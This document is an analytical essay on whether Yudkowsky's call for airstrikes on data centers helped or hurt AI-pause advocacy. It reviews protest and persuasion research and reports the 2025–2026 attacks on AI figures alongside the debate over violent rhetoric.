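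All this research is about protest, whereas the airstrike line appeared in a TIME article. An earlier version of the 2020 paper, *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, defined extreme tactics broadly enough to include "inflammatory rhetoric", which critics would say covers the airstrike line. But the definition also includes blocking traffic and damaging property, so a result for the whole category doesn't show how much harm rhetoric does on its own.

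The largest experiment is the least encouraging for radicals. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* tested a representative sample of 8,001 French citizens, some of whom read about a peaceful march, an occupied office, blocked public transport or damaged infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme protests caused larger losses. A more moderate climate group gained no support. The French study had almost five times as many participants as the American climate experiment, so it had a better chance of detecting a gain of the size Simpson and colleagues reported.

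Other experiments have found harm only to people's views of the activists themselves. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), a team led by Nylund had 178 Australian psychology students and 511 people in Britain read about either a peaceful rally or a blockade with spray paint. The blockade put people off the activists, but the team found no sign that it reduced support for the wider movement or for climate action. Joly and colleagues likewise found in a 2025 survey experiment that people disliked obstructive protests but did not significantly change their minds about the protesters' goals. Nylund's samples, at least, were much smaller than the French one and could have missed a modest loss of support.

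### A week of protests on a British motorway

An experiment on paper leaves out the months of news coverage, argument and forgetting that follow a real protest. In November 2022, Markus Ostarek, James Ozden and colleagues at Social Change Lab, a group that studies protest movements, came closer to those conditions by studying an actual protest. They knew in advance that Just Stop Oil, a British group opposed to new oil and gas projects, planned to block the M25, the motorway around London, for a week. The polling firm YouGov surveyed 1,741 people just before the protests and reached 1,415 of them again afterwards.

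People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil over those two weeks also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, an older and milder environmental group. For each extra point of awareness, support rose by 0.09 points and identification with the group by 0.14, and neither result is likely to be due to chance. The share of people who supported Friends of the Earth rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

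Campaigners can easily make too much of that rise. Average awareness of Just Stop Oil increased by only 0.21 points, because most people had already heard of the group. Multiplying that by 0.09 gives about 0.02 points of support, a third of the 0.06-point rise in the average. The rest must have come from something else, and an obvious candidate is the COP27 climate summit, which began the day before the blockade. The survey had no comparison group that missed the protests. Anyone who followed the news closely that fortnight would have heard more about both Just Stop Oil and the climate, and the climate news might have warmed them to Friends of the Earth.

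The same people's support for climate policies showed no such benefit, and fell slightly as awareness of Just Stop Oil rose, though the fall could be due to chance. There were also weak signs of polarization: people who had never cared for Friends of the Earth became less favorable to climate policies, while its admirers became more favorable. *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* (Berglund, Davis and Finnerty, 2026) concluded from surveys and press coverage that the group had not turned the public or policymakers against Britain's plan to cut net emissions to zero, but that its effect on support for the climate movement was more ambiguous.

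Social Change Lab's report suggests that the radical flank effect probably works best in a large movement whose radicals and moderates are easy to tell apart. This caveat may be the report's most useful point for the AI debate. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for half a century when the M25 protests began, whereas the signers of the pause letter, the closest thing to a moderate group on AI, had been in the news for a day when the talk of airstrikes began.

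### Extreme proposals that make others look centrist

The Overton window argument is about policies, but protest experiments ask people how they feel about groups. A political scientist tested the argument more directly in six survey experiments on American policy debates. Everyone saw a moderate liberal policy and a moderate conservative one, and some people also saw a more extreme policy on one side. The extreme policy made the moderate policy on the same side look more centrist, and more people preferred the moderate policy as a result. In three experiments in Israel, voters similarly considered politicians more centrist when a more extreme candidate appeared next to them.

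This is the best support for the idea that an extreme *demand* can help a moderate one. The weak effect of agendas in the protest experiments doesn't necessarily contradict it, because participants there were rating campaign groups rather than choosing from a list of policies. People can choose a policy without liking or trusting anyone, but their rating of a group depends on whether they like and trust it. An extreme AI proposal could therefore make a pause look like the middle option to a senator comparing bills, without making the senator like the people lobbying for a pause any more.

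In the American experiments, the extreme option changed which of the two moderate policies people preferred, but it did not change their views on the issues. Such a shift in preference can be enough to pass a law.

This research applies less clearly to Yudkowsky's line about airstrikes than to his call for a halt. A six-month pause and an indefinite worldwide halt differ in how long AI development would stop, so the call for a halt could have made the pause look moderate even if he had never mentioned enforcement. Airstrikes are a way to deal with a country that refuses to stop, and the milder options are inspections, sanctions and export controls. If the line about airstrikes made anything look moderate, it was probably those options, and only to people who already accepted that some kind of treaty was needed.

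### Asking for a lot and then for less

Defenders of extreme demands sometimes appeal to a sales technique called the door-in-the-face, in which somebody makes a large request, is refused, and then asks for the smaller thing they wanted all along. In the original 1975 experiment, Robert Cialdini's team asked students at Arizona State University to work at a juvenile detention center every week for two years. After everyone refused, the team asked them to take a group of boys from the center to the zoo for two hours. They agreed three times as often as students who were asked only about the zoo trip.

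That study had 72 participants, but its result has been replicated, unlike many famous results in social psychology. In *Does social psychology persist over half a century?*, Genschow, Westfal and colleagues (2021) made the same requests in Germany and found similar rates of agreement. The sample was 410 people on the Cologne campus, according to *Do social psychology findings persist over time*, the lead author's account for SPSP. Hearing a different small request first did not have the same effect, which supports Cialdini's explanation that people see the retreat from a large request as a concession and feel they should make one in return.

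Averaged over many studies, the effect is modest. *50-Year review of the Door-in-the-Face message strategy* (2025) reports a correlation of 0.14 between using the technique and people agreeing to a request, and only 0.08 between using it and people doing what they had agreed to. If about half of the people asked say yes, those correlations correspond to gains of roughly 14 and 8 percentage points. In an earlier analysis, the effect on behavior was not distinguishable from zero.

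The technique also has conditions that a magazine article doesn't meet. *Requester's Acceptance and Non-Acceptance of the Refusal of the Initial Request* (Terrier, Joule and Marfaing, 2011) lists several from earlier reviews, including that the same person must make both requests, face to face and for the same beneficiary. Dillard, Hunter and Burgoon's *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies* adds that the second request must follow soon after the first. A later analysis found that a change of requester mattered but found no significant effect for the delay or the beneficiary, so researchers still dispute some of these conditions.

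In March 2023 the two requests came from different people, and the pause letter came before Yudkowsky's larger demand, when the larger request should have come first. Yudkowsky has never retreated to a smaller demand, so he has made no concession for others to return. Dillard and colleagues found that asking for something small first and something large later works about as well on average as the reverse order, which gives some support to Trevor Levin and others who prefer to collect small wins.

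An advocate could still use the technique in a senator's office by asking for a halt and, after a refusal, for better tracking of chips. But it works badly if the advocate excuses the refusal. Terrier and colleagues had someone ask 168 women at a French university to help a charity on a single Saturday. Of those who heard only that request, 29% agreed, compared with 52% of those who had first refused to give up every weekend for a year. Agreement was 31% when the requester said that refusing the large request was understandable, and 74% when the requester said it was hard to understand why anyone would refuse. Telling a senator that he need not agree, which Soares's idea of courage allows, may be polite and ethical, but it would probably cancel any advantage of asking for a halt first.

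### Where the airstrike line fits

None of these researchers studied a case quite like Yudkowsky's. The table compares the main findings with the airstrike line on the points that seem to matter most.

| Evidence | What was radical | Who was radical | Cause | Effect on moderates | Effect on the movement or its goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues | Tactics and demands, tested separately | A separate group | Familiar | Small gain from tactics, about none from demands | No loss from tactics |
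| Feinberg and colleagues | Tactics | Members of the movement being judged | Familiar | Not tested | Loss |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | Tactics | An activist group | Familiar | No gain | Loss |
| Social Change Lab | Tactics | A separate, well-known group | Familiar | Very small gain | No clear change |
| American policy experiments | Demands | Nobody in particular | Familiar | Gain | People's own views unchanged |
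| The airstrike line | A demand for force by states | One of the cause's best-known figures | New to most people | Unknown | Unknown |

The column on familiarity shows the largest gap. Everyone in these studies already knew what environmentalists and animal rights campaigners were, and could tell that a violent one was unusual. Many readers of TIME knew nothing comparable about people who worry about AI. Psychologists distinguish between contrast, in which an extreme example makes others look mild, and assimilation, in which it makes them look more extreme. Contrast requires something to compare the example with, so assimilation seems more likely for someone who first encounters the subject through a man who wants to bomb data centers. The global health worker who wondered whether Yudkowsky was representative of AI safety was in a similar position. The same reasoning supports the LessWrong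 participant who had stopped worrying about the line by 2025, once many other people had spoken up about AI.

Testori (2026) points out in *Do Words Matter* that research on radical flanks compares factions. Such comparisons don't help Yudkowsky or the halt, since he asked for the halt and the airstrike together. The more relevant result for them is that people think less of whoever is being extreme, and the studies mostly agree on this. In the animal rights experiment, the radical demand lowered support for the group that made it by more than one standard deviation, and radical tactics lowered support by about half of one. The first figure is surely too high for the airstrike line, because it compares an extreme goal with a mild one, whereas Yudkowsky added a method of enforcement to a goal that was already extreme. A loss of a few tenths of a standard deviation among people who noticed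 the line would not be surprising.

For a separate group that wants only a pause, the effect is probably much smaller and could help or hurt. At best, the group might gain about four points out of 100, the effect found for radical tactics, among readers who see the airstrike line and the group's proposal close together and know that they come from different people. The results for agendas suggest an effect closer to zero. A loss of a few points is about as plausible as a gain, especially among readers who saw the line first and took it for the campaign's official position. The policy experiments give slightly more reason for hope about lawmakers choosing between written proposals, although no participant had to explain the choice to voters.

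## The 2025–2026 attacks and the argument over violent rhetoric

Mike Solana and Wil Perkins both warned in 2023 that words like Yudkowsky's would lead to private violence, and Perkins thought the violence would then discredit AI safety. Between November 2025 and April 2026, OpenAI locked down its offices because of a threat, someone shot at the home of a councilor who supported a data center, and someone threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's home. Solana and Perkins were right that violence was coming. But a critic who blames the airstrike line in particular would have to show that someone took a call for states to use force as permission to use force himself.

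### The threat, the shooting and the firebomb

In November 2025 Sam Kirchner, a co-founder of Stop AI, allegedly assaulted another member who had refused to give him access to the group's funds. *Radicalized Anti-AI Activist Should Be A Wake Up Call For Doomer Rhetoric*, a Techdirt article by the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt, quotes Stop AI's account. The group said Kirchner had renounced nonviolence, and that the victim feared he might get a weapon and use it on people who work at AI companies. Stop AI expelled him and told the police.

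On November 21, members found Kirchner's home in West Oakland unlocked and empty. OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices that day and told employees to take off their badges when they left. According to the police, callers said he had threatened to "murder people" at several of the offices. He was also due in court that day in a case over blocking OpenAI's doors, and a judge issued a warrant for his arrest when he didn't appear. Goldman reported that he was still missing in mid-April 2026.

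On April 6, 2026, someone fired 13 shots at the Indianapolis home of Ron Gibson, a member of the City-County Council, according to Axios' *City-County Councilor Ron Gibson stands by data center after shooting* (2026). Gibson supported a data center planned for the Martindale-Brightwood neighborhood. His child was home at the time. A note outside the front door read "No Data Centers". Police called the shooting targeted but had not identified a suspect when CBS News covered it. Many people in the county had already opposed data centers without violence. The note's writer gave no reason for objecting, and nothing in the note suggests a fear of extinction.

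Four days later, at about 3:37 a.m., Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a lit Molotov cocktail at Altman's home and set fire to the top of a driveway gate, according to FBI agent Alexis Villalobos's *Criminal Complaint* (2026). At about 5 a.m., he allegedly hit the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there with incendiary devices, a jug of kerosene and a document about AI. Nobody was hurt. That Sunday, police arrested two more people after someone fired a gun near the home, though Fortune (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the shooting had anything to do with Altman.

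California prosecutors charged Moreno-Gama with attempted arson and the attempted murder of Altman and a security guard. The state charges carry 19 years to life, according to Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026). Federal prosecutors also charged him with trying to destroy property with explosives and with possessing an unregistered firearm, a legal category that includes firebombs. In the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the chief federal prosecutor said he would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed it was meant to change public policy.

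Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on May 5 (Newsday, 2026). His public defender, Diamond Ward, says he was suffering from acute psychosis and called the case "a property crime at best", according to Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026). No court had tested the allegations by July 8, when a judge set the preliminary hearing for August 19. At that hearing, prosecutors must show that they have enough evidence for a trial. ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026) reports that he has a diagnosis that could make him eligible for treatment instead of prosecution, but that the defense was not seeking this as of the July hearing.

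### Whether the airstrike line appears in their words

The document that police say they found on Moreno-Gama has three parts. The first, "Your Last Warning", lists names and addresses of AI executives and investors. In it he allegedly wrote that if he was going to urge others to kill, he "must lead by example". The second part is about "our impending extinction", and the third is a letter to Altman. The complaint doesn't mention airstrikes, a treaty or Yudkowsky. But Villalobos quotes only a few sentences from the document, explaining that she included only the facts needed to justify an arrest. The FBI had not released the document by May 1, according to RealClearMarkets' *From Discord to Molotov Cocktails* (2026), so the unquoted text could mention airstrikes.

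Moreno-Gama also published six long posts online between January and March. The Decoder's *Man who firebombed Sam Altman's home* (2026) quotes from one of them, "A Eulogy for Man", in which he compares building advanced AI to inviting conquest by a stronger civilization. He praises "the Warrior", who is willing to die and kill for his ideas. In the quoted passages, he does not mention bombing data centers or governments agreeing to stop AI.

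The most revealing source is an interview Moreno-Gama gave to Longview Investigations in January, less than three months before the attack. He said that the arguments of Yudkowsky, Max Tegmark and Connor Leahy had drawn him into the subject, because they made sense and the other side rarely had good answers. By his own account, then, Yudkowsky influenced him through the case that AI is dangerous. When Moreno-Gama talked about violence, his example was Luigi Mangione, who is accused of murdering the chief executive of a health insurer. He had told one of the reporters that he was interested in "Luigi-ing some tech CEOs", and he said in the interview that many people had been able to excuse Mangione. The written account of the interview doesn't mention airstrikes.

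Kirchner's case is closer to what the critics feared, because he had called for state force before he allegedly threatened to use force himself. In 2024 he said on a podcast that he wanted "an aggressive prosecutor" to charge OpenAI's executives with the attempted murder of eight billion people. Stop AI once proposed life in prison for anyone who exceeded a limit on the computing power used for AI. But prison is an ordinary thing to demand of a government, and making that demand doesn't seem to have changed him. Another member recalled that Kirchner was exasperated by the movement's slow progress and had stopped believing that nonviolence worked.

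### Blame for predicting extinction

Altman first suspected journalists. The New Yorker had published a long, critical article about him days before the attack, and in a blog post that night he called it "incendiary", a word he soon said he regretted. Others blamed people who warn that AI could kill everyone.

*Why Altman (and AI) is under attack* (Wright, 2026) quotes several people who linked the attack to warnings about AI. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, tweeted that the attack was "the logical outcome" of the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global policy, complained that "the Doomers" have a dark view of humanity. According to Gizmodo, he told the San Francisco Standard that spreading such ideas has consequences. Weiss-Blatt read some of Moreno-Gama's posts on the chat platform Discord and concluded that talk of existential risk had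 radicalized him over a long period.

None of these accusations depends on the airstrike line. Krishnan's would apply to any book with that title, whatever enforcement it proposed. Weiss-Blatt told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalize anxious young people "even without explicit calls for violence", which would cover PauseAI as well as Yudkowsky. The most violent sentence she quotes in Techdirt is by Guido Reichstadter, Stop AI's other founder. He wrote in 2024 that if society treated AI developers with precaution proportionate to the danger they cause, many "would have a bullet put through their head". That comes much closer to condoning private violence than anything in the TIME article.

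Some people did bring up the airstrikes. Yudkowsky, who doesn't name them, writes in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* that they claimed his plain words about a treaty "must be a disguised incitement to unlawful violence". But Krishnan had every reason to use the most damaging quotation available, and he chose a book title. Perhaps he saw that a prediction of extinction gives a motive to a lone attacker, who would have no means of carrying out an airstrike.

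Abrams (2026), who studies extremism at George Washington University, argues in *Less Apocalyptic Rhetoric Can Help Mitigate Anti-Tech Violence* that predictions of extinction may cause violence. She writes that people who expect the world to end tolerate more risk and are readier to support extreme acts, and cites the Islamic State and the Unabomber, who spent nearly 20 years mailing bombs to stop modern technology. But she also cites a 2022 poll in which nearly 40% of Americans believed they were living in the end times. That would be about 100 million adults, hardly any of whom attack anyone, so the belief is almost useless for predicting who will turn violent, though it may matter for a few unstable people.

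Abrams counts AI executives, including Altman and Elon Musk, among those who spread the fear. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* makes the same complaint about Altman's request that everyone "de-escalate the rhetoric", because he and other AI chief executives had spent a decade describing AI in existential terms. If such talk is to blame, the companies share the blame.

Wright thinks nobody is morally responsible for violence they neither wanted nor encouraged, though he considers it fair to ask which kinds of speech make it more likely. He suspects people go to extremes partly because they feel the rich have closed off peaceful ways of regulating AI. His example is Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, who gave $50 million to a political fund that opposes many AI rules. Wright admits he is speculating about what Moreno-Gama thought, but Moreno-Gama did complain in his essay that "a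 few insecure men at the top" had made the choice for everyone.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, gave Goldman a similar explanation. He said the Luddites, English textile workers who opposed new machinery in the 19th century, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints. He warned against confusing groups that want regulation or a pause with groups that want to destroy technology, and thought it wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of such campaigns. If Ward is right about her client's psychosis, though, neither the rhetoric nor the lobbying explains much.

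### Yudkowsky's distinction between lawful and unlawful force

In his March 2023 note, Yudkowsky used the shooting of a city councilor over housing rules as an example of unlawful force. Three years later, someone shot at a councilor's front door over a data center. On Yudkowsky's view, it wouldn't matter whether the data center was a bad idea. He was careful not to equate lawful with right, and allowed that one could make a case for John Brown, the American abolitionist who took up arms against slavery.

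Yudkowsky writes in the 2026 essay that a bullet makes the same hole whoever fires it, but that people can live with force they can foresee and avoid. He gives the example of a peasant forced to hand over two thirds of the harvest, who is treated unjustly but still knows how to stay alive. Under the treaty Yudkowsky wants, Altman would have to fear only his country, state, county and city, as he does now, and would know that the law forbade him to build a superintelligence.

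The essay then addresses people who might agree with all this and still feel desperate enough to attack someone. Yudkowsky answers that violence would not work. He had already argued that a halt is useful only if it applies everywhere, and private violence can't achieve that. If Demis Hassabis tried to shut down Google DeepMind, Google would fire and replace him. If a government ruined one AI company, its rivals would buy the chips it had planned to buy, because Nvidia can sell every chip it makes. If a researcher died before making a discovery, someone else would make another a few months later.

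He argues that it therefore doesn't matter how sure anyone is of the danger. A parent whose child has cancer gains nothing by killing puppies, whether the diagnosis is 50% certain or 99.9%. He also points out that people who feared nuclear war after 1945 worked for decades on agreements to keep the weapons from spreading, rather than attacking the owners of uranium mines.

He writes that violence also loses a movement public sympathy, and he thinks accelerationists know it. Some of them had taunted people who fear extinction for not acting on their beliefs, and he tells young readers that opponents would be afraid to taunt them if violence threatened AI companies. The advice is good, but the inference is shaky, since people also taunt others to expose what they see as hypocrisy, or for fun. One reader told him that a post he had quoted was a joke making the same point as his essay.

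### Objections to the distinction

The simplest objection is that an airstrike is violence even when a government orders it. Yudkowsky mostly concedes this but replies that ordinary people still care whether they can avoid the violence. That test works less well for an airstrike than for a tax. A government can foresee an attack on its illegal data center and shut it down, but the technicians working there may have no say in that decision, especially in North Korea.

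He also uses "lawful" in an unusual sense. He asks that force be foreseeable and avoidable, and a clear public warning would make a strike on a non-signatory meet that standard. But the warning would not settle doubts about whether the UN Charter permits the strike. Someone who hears "lawful force" will probably assume that the law permits it.

A reader who lives in Russia also objected that states can be lawless. The reader wrote that Russian laws are designed so that everyone breaks them, which lets officials punish anyone they choose. People can't avoid such force, even though it comes from uniformed officials. Yudkowsky limits his claim to a "high-functioning ideal state", but his treaty has to work in the real world, and his book imagines Russia as one of the enforcing powers. He could answer that governments often keep agreements with each other while mistreating their own citizens.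 Another reader cited the English Parliament's war against Charles I, arguing that Parliament's force was legitimate because it upheld rules the king was breaking, not because Parliament was part of the state. This argument is hard to apply to AI because any armed group can claim to be upholding rules that the government has broken.

The objection most relevant to the attacks is that a belief in certain extinction will override any rule. The political newsletter Dossier wrote that people who warn of extinction have built a movement with "a structural incentive to commit political violence". The AI Daily Brief summarized the argument by asking why someone facing a truly existential threat would be allowed only to write op-eds. Solana had made much the same argument in 2023 about people who call abortion murder.

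Yudkowsky's point about the puppies answers this only if private violence is useless, and some of his readers weren't sure it is. Someone who values a delay of a few months might hope to gain it by frightening executives. Several readers guessed that the firebomber had reasoned roughly this way. Yet when Longview asked Moreno-Gama in January whether someone should kill Altman, he said no, because one person wouldn't make "that much of a dent". He had apparently accepted part of Yudkowsky's argument before the attack. The document he allegedly carried included an appeal for others to join him, which suggests how he got around that part.

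Yudkowsky's remark that companies can replace anyone is a weaker argument against a wave of attacks than against a single one. A better argument against a wave is that it would turn voters against the cause and give governments a reason to protect the companies. One reader asked what people should do when "the Law refuses to act". Another answered that anyone hoping to stop AI by private force would have to defeat the American and Chinese militaries, which is much harder than passing a law.

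Some people asked whether Yudkowsky would approve of terrorism if it worked. He said no on Twitter and linked to his old essay on why good ends don't justify bad means among humans. In the 2026 essay he passes over the moral argument quickly, because some readers would find it unconvincing. One sympathetic reader thought this was a mistake with the general public, because most people expect to hear that terrorism is wrong, and someone who offers a long proof that it would fail sounds as if he might change his mind.

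### How the campaign groups responded

PauseAI condemned the attack within two days, writing that "violence against anyone is antithetical to everything we stand for". It said Moreno-Gama had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier, posted 34 messages and had no other role. In December 2025 he wrote there that "it's time to actually act", and a moderator warned him that calls for violence would get him banned. After the attack PauseAI banned his account. A moderator began deleting his messages, as the group does after any ban, but stopped when they realized investigators might need them. PauseAI also warned that people with no peaceful way to act on their fears may end up acting alone.

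He had also joined Stop AI's online forum and asked whether talking about violence would get him banned. When the group said yes, he stopped posting. The group also said that it had removed both Kirchner and Reichstadter in 2025 and that its current leaders were committed to nonviolence. Valerie Sizemore, one of those leaders, told Goldman that some members were worried about being linked to the attack. She thought peaceful organizing mattered all the more, because it gives people "something other than violence to do".

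Holly Elmore of PauseAI US was flying to Washington for a demonstration and meetings with Congress when the attack happened, and faced questions about it on landing. She said the group was "being really smeared", although Moreno-Gama had posted on a global server that her organization doesn't use for organizing. The attack thus drew attention away from the work the group wanted to be known for. The campaign had already lost some publicity material after Kirchner disappeared, when the podcaster John Sherman took down his interview with Kirchner and a documentary about Stop AI that had been viewed 60,000 times.

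Larger effects are harder to see. The groups gave Goldman no figures for members or donations, and figures from five days after the attack would have been too early to mean much. The Future of Life Institute condemned violence on the day of the attack, and Goldman still listed it as PauseAI's largest single funder the following week.

Public worry about AI doesn't seem to have fallen sharply. Pew's February poll, taken before the firebombing, and AP-NORC's September poll found nearly the same share of Americans saying that AI was moving too fast, although Semafor's September figure was lower. Five months after the attack, Sanders still proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. But people who fear AI can also distrust the groups that campaign against it, and the polls didn't ask about those groups.

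The visible damage to the campaign came from the attackers' fear of extinction and their time on activists' forums. Yudkowsky's remark about airstrikes did, however, complicate his own response. PauseAI could condemn all violence in a sentence, but he had to condemn the firebombing while explaining at length why governments should be ready to bomb a data center.
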